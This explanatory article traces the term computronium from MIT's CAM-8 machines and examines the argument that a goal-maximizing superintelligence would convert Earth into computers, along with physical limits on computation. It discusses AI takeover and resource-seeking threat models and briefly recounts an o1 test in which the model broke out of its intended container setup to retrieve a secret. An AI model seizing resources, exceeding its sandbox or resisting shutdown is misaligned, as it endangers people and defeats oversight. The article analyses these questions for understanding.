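# Computronium: matter optimized for computation, and whether a superintelligence would convert the world into it

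## The MIT cellular-automaton machines and the origin of the word

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as much as possible. Some writers mean as much as the laws of physics allow, and others mean as much as a given technology allows, which can be far less. The word matters in debates about AI because some people argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would have reason to turn the Earth, and then everything else within its reach, into computronium.

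The word "computronium" comes from the Information Mechanics Group at MIT, which built special-purpose computers for simulating physics from around 1980. Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus designed the machines, and their reasons for the design carried over into most later ideas of what computronium would be like.

### Grids that can run backwards

In this literature, an operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. It is much smaller than the floating-point operation that manufacturers use to rate their computers, which is a full arithmetic step on long numbers. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each holding one or a few bits, in which the same rule updates every cell from the states of its neighbours. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are 1, keeps its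 state if exactly two are, and otherwise becomes 0.

The Game of Life loses information. A lone 1 surrounded by 0s turns into a 0, and nobody can tell from the blank patch whether it ever held a 1. A rule is reversible if it never loses information, so that every earlier state of the grid can be recovered from the present one. Reversible computing is computing that uses only reversible steps.

*Crystalline Computation* (Margolus, 1998) gives a simple reversible rule based on the Ising model, a grid of two-valued "spins" that physicists have used since the 1920s. Each cell on a square grid holds one bit, which flips only when exactly two of the cell's four neighbours are 1. This condition keeps the total energy constant. Each pair of neighbouring cells has a bond whose energy depends only on whether their bits agree, and a cell with two 1s and two 0s around it agrees with half its neighbours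 both before and after it flips.

If all the cells were updated at once, this bookkeeping would fail, because a cell's neighbours would be changing too. Margolus therefore colours the grid like a checkerboard and updates the white cells, then the black cells, keeping the other colour fixed each time. This also makes the rule reversible. For example, a white cell that holds 0 and has neighbours 1, 1, 0 and 0 flips to 1. Its neighbours are all black and have not changed, so applying the rule to the white cells again flips it back to 0. A white cell that does not flip the first time does not flip the second time either. Applying the same steps in the opposite order runs the whole grid backwards.

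Reversible grids also go far longer without repeating a state. On a grid of about 2,000 by 2,000 cells, Life typically passes through fewer than 2<sup>14</sup> of the 2<sup>4,194,304</sup> possible configurations before it starts to repeat. Under a reversible rule, each state has only one predecessor, so the grid keeps producing new states until it returns to the one it started from.

### Why the densest computer would resemble a crystal

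Margolus (1984), in *Physics-Like Models of Computation*, presented reversible cellular automata as a step towards models of computing closer to fundamental physics. Toffoli and Margolus (1990), in *Invertible Cellular Automata*, held that computer science should supply abstract models of whatever computing apparatus people can ultimately build out of the physical world. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, claimed that only a machine whose parts interact locally, as physical things do, can reach the greatest density of computation that physics permits.

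The argument starts from the finite speed of signals. Parts of a computation that have to exchange results quickly must lie close together, and the faster the elements run, the closer they must lie. Conventional computers hide this constraint from the programmer, but at some speed they no longer can, and the layout of the program has to follow the layout of the hardware in space. The case for uniformity rests more on engineering than on physics. A repeating array of identical elements is easier to design, build, control and test than an irregular machine, and its builders can extend it indefinitely. The case for reversibility is that microscopic physics is itself reversible, so a reversible rule can in principle run directly on quantum-scale parts. Reversibility also avoids the heat that erasing bits gives off, which is hard to remove from inside a solid block of processors.

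Edward Fredkin, who headed the MIT group, devised a model of computation based on colliding billiard balls. In the model, two paths cross at a point. If balls arrive along both paths, they collide and leave along displaced paths; if only one arrives, it carries straight on. If a ball stands for 1 and its absence for 0, a ball appears on a displaced path only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With fixed mirrors to steer the balls, such collisions suffice for any logic circuit, and reversing all the velocities runs the circuit backwards. Margolus translated the model into a cellular automaton that updates the grid in two-by-two blocks, showing that a local, uniform and reversible medium can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and space.

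The drawback is that the programmer has to lay every problem out in space. Margolus openly accepted that the irregular parts of a task would go into the program while the hardware stayed regular.

### CAM-8

Toffoli built the group's first machine out of frustration, because the graphics workstations of the day took minutes to compute each new state of a grid. His hardware kept the grid in memory chips and scanned it like a video picture, applying the rule to each cell on its way to the screen. Toffoli's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) dates the commercial version, CAM-6, to 1985–86. These machines suited small two-dimensional grids that a person could watch on a monitor. By then the group had become interested in simulating fluids with lattice gases, cellular automata in which moving bits represent molecules, which required large three-dimensional grids.

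Margolus designed CAM-8 to run cellular automata. It divides the grid evenly among identical modules connected to their neighbours. Each module stores its share of the cells in ordinary memory. It updates them one at a time, in lockstep with the other modules, by reading a cell's bits, finding their new values in a lookup table and writing them back. The machine moves information across the grid by shifting an entire layer of bits, one from every cell, in some direction.

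The prototype had 8 modules, 64 megabytes of memory and a 25-megahertz clock, roughly the hardware of a cheap 1993 workstation. It performed about 3 billion cell updates a second with one bit per cell, on grids of up to half a billion cells, and about 200 million with 16 bits per cell. Both rates correspond to about 3.2 billion bits a second, because each of the 8 modules rewrote 16 bits 25 million times a second. Margolus reported that this matched the best published supercomputer speeds for the same kind of calculation.

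CAM-8 still fell far short of the machine implied by the argument about signals and space, a fully parallel one in which every cell would do its own computing. In CAM-8, a single processor served millions of cells in turn. Margolus called it "vastly inferior" to a fully parallel machine and hoped it would make researchers want one.

On the whole it did not, and Margolus later gave several reasons. While the group was building CAM-8, lattice gases proved poorly suited to fast, turbulent flows, the application that had caused most of the excitement. Researchers moved to methods that used the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary computers. Most of them already had access to supercomputers, which by his estimate were a thousand times less cost-effective for this work but came with familiar software. Margolus also writes on his home page that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department,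 cancelled all its parallel-processing projects before anyone had built a CAM-8 large enough for the problems he cared about. Toffoli's list of grants roughly supports this. It shows $2.8 million from DARPA for CAM-8 in 1989–91 and about $180,000 for renewals and extensions in 1992–95, though the agency also paid $670,000 in 1994 for work on "nanoscale parallel computation".

Despite the setback, Margolus still expected in 1998 that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be large crystalline arrays of identical reversible elements. With elements the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of this "computeronium" (his spelling) would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers at the time combined. He did not expect these to be quantum computers, because he thought keeping a large superposition intact would be worth the trouble only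 for special tasks. The forecast rests on the argument about signals, heat and ease of construction. CAM-8 is little evidence for it, because a machine made of ordinary memory chips could not test what molecular parts would do.

### Dating the word

The word "computronium" dates from at least as early as 17 February 1990, when Science News published Ivan Amato's feature *Computronium*, subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates". Writers usually trace it to a later article by Amato, published in *Science* in August 1991. In the passage of the feature quoted in Wiktionary's entry *computronium*, Toffoli told Amato that he thought of CAM-8 as computronium, a flexible "element" able to mimic every other element and particle, real or imagined. CAM-8 did not yet exist. According to Toffoli's chronology, the contract to build it started in 1989 and the first working units arrived in 1992.

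Margolus used the word in a different sense in a chapter of *Nanotechnology: Research and Perspectives* (1992). He compared making ever smaller computers to refining, a gradual concentration of the computing power inherent in physical law, and asked, "Can we achieve 100% pure 'Computronium'?" The book collects the proceedings of a conference held in October 1989. The Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* lists a talk by Margolus on 29 October, "Theoretical limits to computation", nearly four months before the feature in *Science News*. If he used the word in that talk, his sense of it is at least as old as Toffoli's, but the programme gives only the title. It is safest to say that the word was current in the MIT group by early 1990 and that Toffoli is the first person known to have used it in print.

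Toffoli's sense soon had a second name, "programmable matter". EPFL, the Swiss technical university, attributes the term to a 1991 paper by Toffoli and Margolus, though Toffoli had lectured under that title at Argonne National Laboratory in 1990. EPFL describes programmable matter as a mass of tiny computing elements spread through space, each communicating only with its nearest neighbours, and gives CAM-8 as an example. Since "programmable matter" could now refer to a medium that imitates, the meaning of "computronium" could shift towards Margolus's question of how much computing a piece of matter can do.

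### From imitation to maximum efficiency

Much of that drift happened on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human life and intelligence. In November 1998 a member asked Eugene Leitl, who had been using the word there, whether he had invented it. Leitl (1998) replied by pasting Margolus's passage on crystalline arrays. A transhumanist glossary preserved Leitl's own definition of computronium as matter that supports computation, especially "artificial substances suitable for high efficiency computation". That definition is broad enough that an ordinary silicon chip might qualify.

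Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave a more demanding definition. In a message to the list on 24 December 2001, he defined computronium as matter transformed from its natural state into a computer of "the maximum physically achievable efficiency". He added that what counts as computronium varies with the level of technology one postulates. These two statements conflict, because a physical maximum does not depend on anyone's technology, and much later confusion over how powerful computronium would be comes from switching between them. Yudkowsky thought that "rod logic", a design for mechanical computers with molecular rods as moving parts, was probably too primitive to qualify, although by his figures a kilogram of it could hold a trillion processors. Its basic elements used hundreds or thousands of atoms each. He thought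 a three-dimensional quantum cellular automaton, a recognisable descendant of the MIT crystal, was more likely. The same message defined "seed AI", an AI designed to improve itself, and "hard takeoff", a Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) that unfolds within hours or weeks. Yudkowsky explained that most hard-takeoff scenarios involve AI partly because an AI could probably absorb huge amounts of computing power very quickly.

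Robert Bradbury, who was working out a design for a computer the size of a solar system, doubted that any single best material exists. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, pointed out that the best hardware depends on the problem: a machine built to run neural networks differs from one built to run cellular automata. Anyone with a large computation to do therefore faces a choice between starting at once on the general-purpose hardware to hand and first spending time to design and build something better suited to the task. Rebuilding has costs of its own. The best design may need rare elements, and converting one kind of computer into another takes time and energy, so that beyond some point a general-purpose machine wins after all. Bradbury concluded that computronium would always be "semi-optimized special purpose hardware", under constant reconstruction, and that nobody could specify the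 best architecture without a theory of what advanced intelligences would want to think about. (He was less reliable on history. He credited the word to the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, in May 1999, nine years after *Science News* had printed it.)

Bradbury's objection still partly applies to Margolus's crystal. As a universal machine, the crystal can carry out any computation, but a circuit designed for one task can finish sooner than a uniform array that has to simulate that circuit. The objection has much less force against a bare count of operations, because a limit on how many bits a lump of matter can flip per second holds whatever the flips are for. For the same reason, such a count is a poor measure of how much useful work gets done.

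In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark credits the word to Margolus and Toffoli and treats computronium as a state of matter alongside solids, liquids and gases. A substance that stores information needs many long-lived states and must be easy to write to. A gold ring keeps an engraving for years but is hard to rewrite, while the surface of a pond loses one within a second. Computronium also needs complex dynamics, so that its next state depends in an intricate and preferably programmable way on its present one. Tegmark measures it by the number of elementary logical operations it can perform per second, much as a liquid might be characterised by its viscosity. His definition includes no maximum, so any universal computer is computronium, though some are faster than others.

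Discussions of AI have mostly kept the idea that computronium is the best possible matter for computing. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Wiktionary quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it as matter "in a configuration that is optimal for computation", which an AI might produce to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Bradbury would have asked what the configuration was optimal for. That question has an answer in Bostrom's example, because an AI with one fixed goal already knows what it needs to compute and can build its hardware for that purpose.

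## An AI told to prove a theorem: the argument that it would convert the Earth

In a well-known thought experiment, somebody gives a very capable AI the single goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. The AI works out that more computers would improve its chances, and it ends up turning the Earth into computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, though they report only that he once suggested it.

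In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a larger version in which the AI turns the whole Solar System into computronium, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. He uses the case to illustrate "infrastructure profusion", his term for an AI filling much of the reachable universe with equipment to serve a modest-sounding goal.

The AI's final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, is to settle the hypothesis. Making computronium is an instrumental goal, meaning something it wants only because it helps achieve the final goal. Bostrom holds that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, serve so many different final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence.

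### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

1. The AI is a maximizer: it always takes the action that gives it the highest chance of reaching its final goal.
2. More computation always raises that chance.
3. The AI can turn matter into computers at an acceptable cost.
4. Nothing in its goal protects what is there now.
5. Nobody can stop it.

If all five premises hold, the AI converts the Earth. Premises 1 and 4 concern the AI's goals, premises 2 and 3 concern computing and engineering, and premise 5 depends on how the AI's abilities compare with everyone else's.

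### Why a proof might not end the work

An obvious objection is that the AI would stop as soon as it had a proof. This challenges premise 2, since more computation seems to add nothing once the question has an answer. Bostrom replies that a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has reached its goal. In his example, an AI that has to make a million paperclips makes them, then keeps counting them in case it has miscounted. An AI with a proof could likewise keep checking it for mistakes.

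A recent proof shows what an AI would have left to check after proving a theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, the journalist Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the files, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in them is the Riemann hypothesis, and several checking programs in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved, assuming set theory,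 never to accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result and looked forward to work explaining its ideas.

Human mathematicians can stop there. As Williams pointed out, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. For a maximizer, that would still be a chance of failure, however small, and it could reduce that chance by writing more checkers and building more machines to run them. It would have no competing use for the matter, because it has no other goal.

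The reply is sound for a perfect maximizer, but an AI that already has a well-checked proof has little to gain from more checking. Each round removes less doubt than the one before, and taking over a planet is risky. Even a slight chance that people would shut the AI down in response could mean that the attempt lowers its overall chance of success. Such an AI would therefore convert the Earth only if premise 5 holds almost without exception.

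### Goals that are satisfied at "good enough"

The natural remedy is to drop premise 1 and build a satisficer, an AI that stops trying once the result is good enough. Its designers might tell it to become 95% sure that it has settled the hypothesis, and it would gain nothing from being surer than that.

Bostrom doubts that a satisficer is safe. A plan with a 99.9999% chance of success also meets a 95% threshold, so the satisficer has no reason to reject it. People would expect the AI to choose a modest plan because such plans occur to them first, but the goal doesn't make the AI search for plans in that order.

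Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), makes the related argument that satisficing is unstable because building a maximizer is one way to satisfice. A very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might do so because it takes the least effort, and a lazy AI might likewise build a successor that is not lazy or rewrite its own code.

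Both replies show that a satisficer could convert the Earth, but not that it probably would. A satisficer that starts with the plans that need the fewest resources and stops at the first one that passes would have settled for a checked Lean file. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how the AI generates and orders its plans, which the phrase "good enough" doesn't specify.

Yudkowsky also expects commercial pressure to work against easygoing AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, he wrote, the company would call it a failure and build another. His main evidence that training for hard problems produces tenacity was an episode in OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The model had to break into a piece of software, but the software had failed to start because of a fault in the test set-up. o1 scanned the network, found a way to control the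 host machine's containers and started a new copy of the broken container with a command that returned the secret text it was supposed to steal. This is a good example of an AI getting round an obstacle that its designers had not planned, but it is weaker evidence of a drive to gather resources, because o1 took only what it needed to finish one task.

### What the 2026 proof took

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computation Alpöge's proof took. The pseudonymous blogger Grey Enlightenment complained about this in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) and noted that, besides the Lean files, there was an unpublished AI-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. The blogger had recently spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extras for a smaller mathematical result, and guessed that Alpöge had used at least a thousand times as much computation.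 Little evidence supports this guess, but even if it is far too low, the work ran on computers that already existed in 2026, which are a minute fraction of the Earth's mass.

Ideas seem to have mattered a great deal. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt by an unreleased version of Claude, which failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he saw how to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result,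 to 16 November.

At least for this theorem, then, a proof takes less hardware than the thought experiment assumed. A superintelligence would presumably have found one long before it had converted a continent, so the argument that it would convert the Earth now depends on the claim that it would keep checking the proof forever.

The proof is much weaker evidence about motive. Claude did not try to take over the world's computers, but it was working with a human mathematician, and nobody has shown that it is a maximizer. It also lacked the means to convert a planet or to resist being switched off, so premises 3 and 5 were false in its case. We therefore cannot infer from its good behaviour what an AI would do if all five premises held.

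In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky instead called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", since people had named it in advance as a warning sign. He argued that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything that can be tested, including the improvement of AI itself. This argument bears on premises 3 and 5, which are about ability. Williams thought it equally possible that such skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that an AI could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding.

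### How much a planet would add to the search

Premise 2 concerns whether more computation helps, and leaves open how much. Suppose that an AI searches blindly, trying every string of bits until one of them encodes a proof. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to try. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kg, so going from one kilogram of hardware to an Earth's mass of it multiplies the number of tries in a given time by about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 2<sup>82</sup>. The AI can then search strings that are 82 bits longer. At eight bits a character, that is about ten characters of text. Adding the mass of the Sun, which is some 330,000 times that of the Earth, gains a further 18 bits. (The real gain would be smaller, because a computer the size of a planet has trouble getting rid of its heat.)

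An actual proof is far longer than ten characters. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check there. A blind search using all the matter in the Solar System could not have found even this shorter proof.

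A better algorithm can speed up a computation far more than extra matter can. Searching through all 200-bit strings takes 2<sup>200</sup> steps. A method that needs only the square root of that number reduces the steps by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, which is about 200,000 times the gain that the Earth's mass would provide. Bradbury's choice between starting at once and first designing better hardware applies here too, and an AI would often do better to think about its method before it started converting the planet.

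The 82-bit figure holds only if each added bit doubles the computation a search needs, and computer scientists recently had to give up one version of that assumption. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation does not make 3-SAT easy to solve.

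This affects premise 2 in two opposite ways. A given problem needs less hardware than people had thought, but adding hardware also increases the size of the problems that can be solved by more than they had thought. In an invented example, a problem with *n* variables takes 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps. A computer that can perform 2<sup>100</sup> steps can handle 10,000 variables, and one with 2<sup>82</sup> times the power can handle about 33,000. Under the doubling rule, the same increase in power would raise the limit only from 100 variables to 182.

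These figures challenge the "acceptable cost" in premise 3, because conversion takes time and involves risk, and for many problems the AI would get very little in return. They don't refute premise 2, since a perfect maximizer accepts any gain, however small, that outweighs what it gives up.

### Whether it would spare the Earth

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the Solar System is so big that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. They accept that the AI would gather resources, but deny that the last small portion, the Earth, would be worth taking. On the brute-force figures, the Earth would indeed add little, since its mass would extend the search by only about four millionths of a bit for an AI that had already converted the Sun.

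Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight responds to the argument that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because it would lose little by doing so. He imagined a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its light, now usually called a Dyson swarm. The Earth covers about 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up that fraction of the sunlight. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time, was $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. The comparison is meant only to show that an agent has no reason to give up even a small amount for something it does not want at all.

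Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that humans could buy their sunlight through trade. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but not that keeping a trading partner alive is always worth more than taking the resources it lives on. When cars arrived, for example, the work of many horses was no longer worth the price of their hay.

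The strongest answers deny premise 4, that nothing in the AI's goal protects what is there now, rather than disputing this reasoning. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An extremely slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough to prevent many of the deaths from industrial expansion, though according to the same notes it would probably do little against some other causes of death in a takeover.

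Both sides nearly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might spare it if the AI had some fondness for something that lives there. The two sides disagree about whether real AIs would have any such fondness, which doesn't depend on the size of the Solar System. Minsky's AI has none by definition, since it cares only about proving one theorem. An AI trained on human writing and approval might well care about people a little, although it might also care about a distorted version of them.

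In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence would not need humans as workers or trading partners and would not leave them in peace, partly because it would have other uses for the resources they live on. They also point out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. That gives an AI a reason to disarm humanity even if the Earth's matter is worth almost nothing to it, but it could do so without converting the planet.

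### Whether AIs in general would seek resources

The argument about Minsky's AI matters in practice only if real AIs would resemble it. Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence can show that they would. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The first can be true without the second. A stolen fortune would help most people with most of their plans, but few try to steal one.

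Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis with decision theory. He supposes that an agent's final desires are picked at random and asks which choices would then tend to be rational. He finds three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that keep more options open later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the case for catastrophe gets weak support at best.

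Defenders of the argument can answer in two ways. First, resources usually do keep options open, so Gallow's third bias may often lead to the same behaviour. Second, companies train their AIs to solve hard problems rather than picking their desires at random, and MIRI's essay predicts that this training will produce tenacity. The second answer is better, but it relies on a prediction about training instead of a theorem about rational agents, and that prediction needs evidence of its own.

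Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument also needs a clear account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Premises 1 and 2 supply one by treating promotion as raising a probability. Even a gain of a four-millionth of a bit then counts as promotion, which is why such small gains can have large consequences in the story. An agent that ignored gains below some threshold would behave quite differently.

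Even an AI that wants power may not want it enough to destroy its competitors. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with states, which seek power but don't always obliterate their competitors, in part because they may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. States also fear retaliation, so their restraint is an imperfect guide to how an AI that nobody could stop would behave.

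### Computronium as a means and as an end

Bostrom's other example, the AI with the euphoric digital minds, has a stronger reason to convert matter than the theorem-prover. Its goal is as much pleasure as possible, and to save computation it might build the minds without memory, language or anything else its definition of pleasure did not require. Writers on the subject call matter arranged this way "hedonium". Computronium is still a means here, but extra hardware serves this goal much better. Compared with a single kilogram, an Earth's mass of hardware adds 82 bits to a blind search, but it could run about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> times as many happy minds. The goal also has no natural stopping point, so the AI would keep building even if it had no doubt about its success.

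A few people have valued something close to computronium for its own sake. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that building godlike machines could be humanity's highest purpose, even though he expected a terrible war over whether to build them. Yudkowsky once held a similar view, writing in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself. By 2001 he was working on how to make such an AI friendly to humans, and he later described his early position as a serious mistake.

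Both men valued the intelligence rather than the hardware it would run on, but their view still changes the argument, because they would not have counted the conversion of the Earth as a malfunction. In Minsky's example, the conversion is a side effect that the AI's designers would have desperately wanted to prevent. Someone who thinks that greater intelligence justifies any loss might build a machine to convert the Earth on purpose, and specifying the machine's goal more accurately would then make that outcome more likely.

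## How much one kilogram, or one planet, could compute

The amount of computing an AI could get from converting matter into computers depends on physics and engineering. The best-known estimate of the maximum comes from MIT physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Lloyd calculated that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop", could perform at most about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second if the laws of nature were its only limit.

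### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The calculation starts from a limit on how fast a physical system can change. To flip a bit, a system has to move from one state to another that a measurement can distinguish from it with certainty. Margolus and Levitin (1998) proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes at least πħ/(2*E*), where *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have and ħ is Planck's constant *h* divided by 2π. The system can therefore make at most 2*E*/(πħ) such changes a second.

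The proof is short. A quantum state combines several energy levels, where the level with energy *E<sub>n</sub>* has weight *p<sub>n</sub>* and behaves like a clock hand turning at a speed proportional to its energy. After a time *t*, the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one only if the weighted hands cancel out, so the sums of *p<sub>n</sub>* cos(*E<sub>n</sub>t*/ħ) and *p<sub>n</sub>* sin(*E<sub>n</sub>t*/ħ) must both be zero. For any *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Setting *x* to *E<sub>n</sub>t*/ħ and taking the weighted sum over the levels gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, where *E* is the average energy, so *t* is at least πħ/2*E*.

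One kilogram has an energy of *mc*<sup>2</sup>, about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, for which the formula gives Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. The computer's design doesn't change this limit, because if the energy is divided among twice as many logic gates, each gate runs half as fast.

Lloyd's figure uses the rate at which a system can alternate between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states can go only half as fast. *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics* (Margolus 2021, now listed as *The maximum distinctness of physical systems*, 2025) derives both rates from one formula. If a system passes through *N* distinct states that are on average τ seconds apart, then 2*E*τ/*h* is at least (*N* − 1)/*N*. With two states this is the original bound, and with a great many the minimum time doubles. The formula is a quantum version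 of Nyquist's rule in telecommunications, which limits how many separate values a signal can carry per second in a given range of frequencies. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with some chance of being in every one of its possible states always falls short of the two-state bound, so warm matter cannot reach it exactly. These corrections matter little for a figure of around 10<sup>50</sup>.

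Memory depends on how many distinguishable states the matter can be in, which physicists measure as entropy. To find the maximum entropy, Lloyd supposed that the whole kilogram had turned into radiation filling the litre. It could then hold about 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, at a temperature of 5.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> K, nearly 40 times that of the centre of the Sun. Squeezing the computer into a smaller space would reduce its memory but not its speed. Compressed into a black hole, it would hold about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits and evaporate in about 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds.

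In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms and does no computing. Lloyd's computer would have to release all of that energy, equivalent to 21 million tons of TNT, while keeping every particle under exact control. He compared its memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". It would also have to remove its errors. By radiating from its whole surface, it could expel about 7 × 10<sup>40</sup> faulty bits a second, so it could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, the power flowing through the litre would be 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

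Lloyd warned that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". He also gave a lower figure for ordinary matter, about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second for one kilogram. This assumes that each of the kilogram's roughly 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei holds one bit, and that the bits flip at the speed of electrical interactions between atoms.

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), Igor Markov, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, sorted such limits by how closely real machines can approach them. He judged Lloyd's limit "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". He noted that chips improving at their historical pace would take about 150 years to reach it, but industry forecasts expected that pace to last only another 10 to 20 years. He also asked how anyone would remove the heat from a computer that ran on the energy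 in its own mass.

### Heat and the surface of a planet

Heat gives a much tighter limit. According to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at temperature *T* gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Microscopic physics never loses information, so if a memory cell ends up as 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before, the difference must survive somewhere else. Unless another part of the computer records it, it goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. Ordinary logic gates discard information too. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 isn't enough to determine the input.

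At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A planet-sized computer could lose heat only through its surface. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> m<sup>2</sup>, and at 300 K each square metre can radiate about 459 watts, for a total of about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. This is more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the computer would need another source of power. At the minimum energy per bit, it could erase about 8 × 10<sup>37</sup> bits a second, or roughly 10<sup>13</sup> for each kilogram of the Earth. Lloyd's figure for a kilogram is about 37 orders of magnitude higher.

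Running the computer hotter speeds it up, but its power use grows faster than its speed. The power it radiates grows as *T*<sup>4</sup> and the energy needed for each erasure grows as *T*, so erasures per second grow as *T*<sup>3</sup>. Doubling the Earth's temperature to 600 K would let it erase eight times as many bits per second, but would take sixteen times as much power. At 3,000 K, far above the melting point of steel, the gain would be only a thousandfold. To match Lloyd's rate per kilogram by heating alone, the planet would have to reach about 10<sup>15</sup> K.

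The total of 8 × 10<sup>37</sup> does not depend on the Earth's mass. A very thin hollow shell of the same size would have the same limit. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, eight grams of hardware could perform enough operations to reach the whole planet's limit on erasures, if something could carry the heat away from the hardware and spread it over the planet's surface.

Present-day chips would also fill the allowance with very little material. The fastest supercomputer on the June 2026 TOP500 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses the LX2 processor. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma 2026) gives its speed as 60.3 trillion 64-bit floating-point operations a second, at 690 watts. One LX2 would need 1.5 m<sup>2</sup> of the Earth's surface to cool it, and the whole surface could cool about 340 trillion of them. If each weighed a kilogram with its fittings, their total mass would be less than a ten-billionth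 of the Earth's.

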